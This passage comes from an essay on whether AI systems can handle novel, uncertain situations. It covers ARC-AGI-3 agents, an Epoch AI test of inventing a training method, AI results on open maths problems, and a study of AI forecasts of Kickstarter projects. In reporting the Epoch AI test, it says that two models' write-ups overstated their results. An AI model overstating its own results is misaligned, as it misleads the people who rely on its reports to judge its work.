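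Less powerful systems can learn this way too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model on one graphics processor for nine hours without internet access, and it scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The agents tried short series of actions and saved both confirmed and rejected rules in files. The model was not trained on the test games but adapted through its notes, like the agents on the simulated island.

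These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only handle situations they were trained on. They also remove one of the clearest advantages humans had over the models in early 2026. But ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. A rule that holds in a game will keep holding under the same conditions, and a mistake only leads to extra actions. The agent can therefore try everything, while some real-world experiments, such as eating an unknown mushroom, are too dangerous to try.

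It is also hard to know how much practice with similar games contributed to the jump. The test games are private, but developers had eight months to practise on the public ones. High scores on the earlier tests in the series didn't guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. As late as November, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the same three tests.

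ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of the ability to invent new ideas, in early 2027. The most informative scores will come from models trained before its release, using harnesses that already existed. A high score eight months later would again reflect both general ability and preparation for the test.

### Inventing a training method

ARC's designers know that every game can be solved, because people have completed each one. Research problems may have no known solution, or one that a model hasn't seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-made one that was absent from their training data.

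After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so we can't tell from their results whether they had become better at inventing such a method.

This is an example of the measurement problem. The test was valid only for models whose knowledge cutoffs came before the method was published. Epoch AI can repeat the exercise with another new method, but the scores will be hard to compare because the second method may be easier to find.

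The result is evidence of a weakness in mid-2026 models, but one method is a small sample. Most human researchers given the same budget would presumably have failed to invent that method too. Epoch AI chose it after someone had already invented it, so the comparison leaves out the human attempts that failed.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI's results in mathematics are far more impressive. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's success doesn't come mainly from searching for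 counterexamples.

Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could have looked up the proof, and a century and a half of attempts by mathematicians suggests that no routine combination of known methods was enough. This makes it difficult to maintain that language models can only interpolate between familiar cases, unless "interpolate" covers nearly everything mathematicians do.

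Mathematics, however, separates two kinds of novelty that often occur together elsewhere. The Riemann hypothesis was a known unknown because mathematicians understood the question, but the idea that would settle it was an unknown unknown until someone thought of it. The 2026 results show that AI can find such ideas, but not whether it can handle a change in the question, because the axioms stay fixed throughout.

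Proofs are also easier to check than most advice. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of succeeding, and a proof checker recognizes every success. Then 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the failures do no harm. This is diversify-and-filter with an almost perfect filter. A doctor treating the first patient poisoned by a new fungus has no such checker and may get only one attempt.

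Having a way to check answers isn't always enough. Epoch AI's models could measure how well each training method worked, but every measurement used up part of their budget. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organizers concluded that AI can work exhaustively through open problems "once they are formalised". For most unforeseen events, formalizing the problem is a large part of the work.

### Predicting which projects will raise money

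Business forecasts come closer to Knight's own subject. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested language models' forecasts for 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects started after every model's training cutoff, and the researchers collected all predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone could know the results.

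Each of 19 models read 500-word summaries of 30 projects, two at a time, and predicted which project would raise more money. Each model compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers also recruited 346 managers, who made three comparisons each, and three investors with MBA training, who ranked all 30 projects on camera without digital help. Neither the people nor the models saw the projects' names or how much money they had raised so far.

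The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final one:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of projects and *dᵢ* is how many places off the forecaster ranked project *i*. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average. The third column of the table expresses each correlation as a typical error, the square root of the average *d*².

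| Forecaster | Correlation | Typical error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% |
| Guessing | 0 | 12 places | 50% |

The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (*p* = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent their profession. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and testing that many raises the chance that one scores high by luck, although several others scored above 0.60. Claude models ranked near the bottom among the models despite strong results on common benchmarks, so someone choosing a forecaster beforehand might have picked a poor one.

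The conditions may also have favoured the models. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, and investors normally see much more than 500 anonymous words. The 346 managers made only about 1,040 comparisons in total, so their combined ranking rests on little more than one judgment for each ordered pair. This makes it weak evidence of what a crowd of managers could do if each judged every project.

Even so, this is a real success at something Knight would have called an estimate, because no two projects are alike and nobody could calculate their prospects like the odds of a die. But Knight also thought there was no sharp line between making estimates and counting past cases, and Kickstarter has thousands of past campaigns. A model can learn from text about them what kinds of products people like to fund.

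### Who writes the question

AI systems have also improved at general forecasting. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) treats as a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year before that.

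The organizers of a forecasting contest must be able to settle its questions later, which restricts them to known unknowns. The question "Will a hospital in Kent report more than ten mushroom poisonings in 2027?" specifies a place and a date, has two possible answers, and can be checked. Whoever writes this question must already have thought mushroom poisoning worth asking about, and the forecaster only has to supply a probability. Keynes's question about the price of copper in twenty years has the same form, although few contests cover such a long period.

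The venture tournament is an even narrower test. Both projects in a pair already exist, and the result is a sum of money known within weeks. The tournament did not require the models to propose a product that nobody was selling or predict a change in crowdfunding itself.

A contest could test some of this by letting forecasters choose which events to predict. Every January, each forecaster would list 100 surprising events that might happen that year, with a probability for each. In December, judges who hadn't seen the lists would choose the year's ten most important surprises, and the organizers would count how many each forecaster had listed. They would have to penalize vague entries, since "a large bank gets into trouble" fits many years. They could do this by giving less credit for events that a forecaster had rated as likely, because a vague entry would need a high probability.

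Such a contest would still miss events that all the forecasters and judges overlooked. But it would reward forecasters for thinking of possibilities themselves, whereas current forecasting questions supply the possibilities in advance. It would also be a fairer way to compare models with people than asking whether either can foresee everything.

### Are some futures impossible to compute?

Management researchers disagree about whether better prediction can remove Knightian uncertainty. Csaszar and colleagues summarize three objections from their field. The first is that strategy depends on new theories, because the relevant data often don't exist yet. The second is that the probabilities may be unknowable, partly because a company's own actions change the outcome. The third is that much of a good manager's knowledge is tacit, so a model can't learn it from text.

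Townsend, Hunt and colleagues develop the second objection in *Are the Futures Computable?* (2025). They distinguish four obstacles to predicting the future of a business:

- **Actor ignorance.** People lack relevant information.
- **Practical indeterminism.** Some processes are too complex or too sensitive to small differences for anyone to predict in practice.
- **Agentic novelty.** People create things that did not exist before.
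- **Competitive recursion.** Competitors react to each other's predictions, which changes what happens.

Ramoglou and colleagues replied in a commentary that AI forces researchers to rethink Knightian uncertainty. There is good reason to do so, because if theorists call a future unknowable on the grounds that people have failed to predict it, a model that predicts it shows that it was knowable. But theorists can also protect the concept from any evidence by declaring, after each successful prediction, that the uncertainty wasn't really Knightian. To avoid this, both sides would have to say beforehand which predictions they consider impossible.

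The venture tournament mainly provides evidence about actor ignorance, since the models made better use of the same 500 words than the managers did. It is also evidence against the objection about tacit knowledge, at least for ranking early-stage products, because models without business experience outperformed people who had it. It provides little evidence about practical indeterminism, because small differences have little time to grow over a forecast of a few weeks.

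It also does not test competitive recursion, because nobody acted on the predictions. Suppose a town can support three mushroom farms, and a widely used model advises 40 people who are thinking of starting one. If the model predicts a shortage of mushrooms, all 40 start farms and cause a glut. Predicting a glut would deter all 40 and cause a shortage, so either prediction would turn out false, however much the model knows about mushrooms.

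Some such futures can still be computed. If the model advises each of 40 people to start a farm with a probability of 3 in 40, the expected number of farms is three, which is consistent with its forecast of about three. But this calculation requires a list of everyone involved and everything they might do, so it fails if one of the 40 does something that isn't on the list, such as finding a way to grow mushrooms in people's kitchens.

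The evidence from mathematics supports both sides on agentic novelty, the obstacle closest to the invention of the wheel. AI can evidently produce new ideas that people had failed to find, so people are no longer the only source of novelty. For the same reason, AI can make the world harder to predict. Between 1992 and 2025, mathematicians resolved fewer than one of djbinder's 100 problems per year on average. A forecaster who relied on that record in early 2026 would have expected at most one to be resolved in the following six months, but 32 were resolved.
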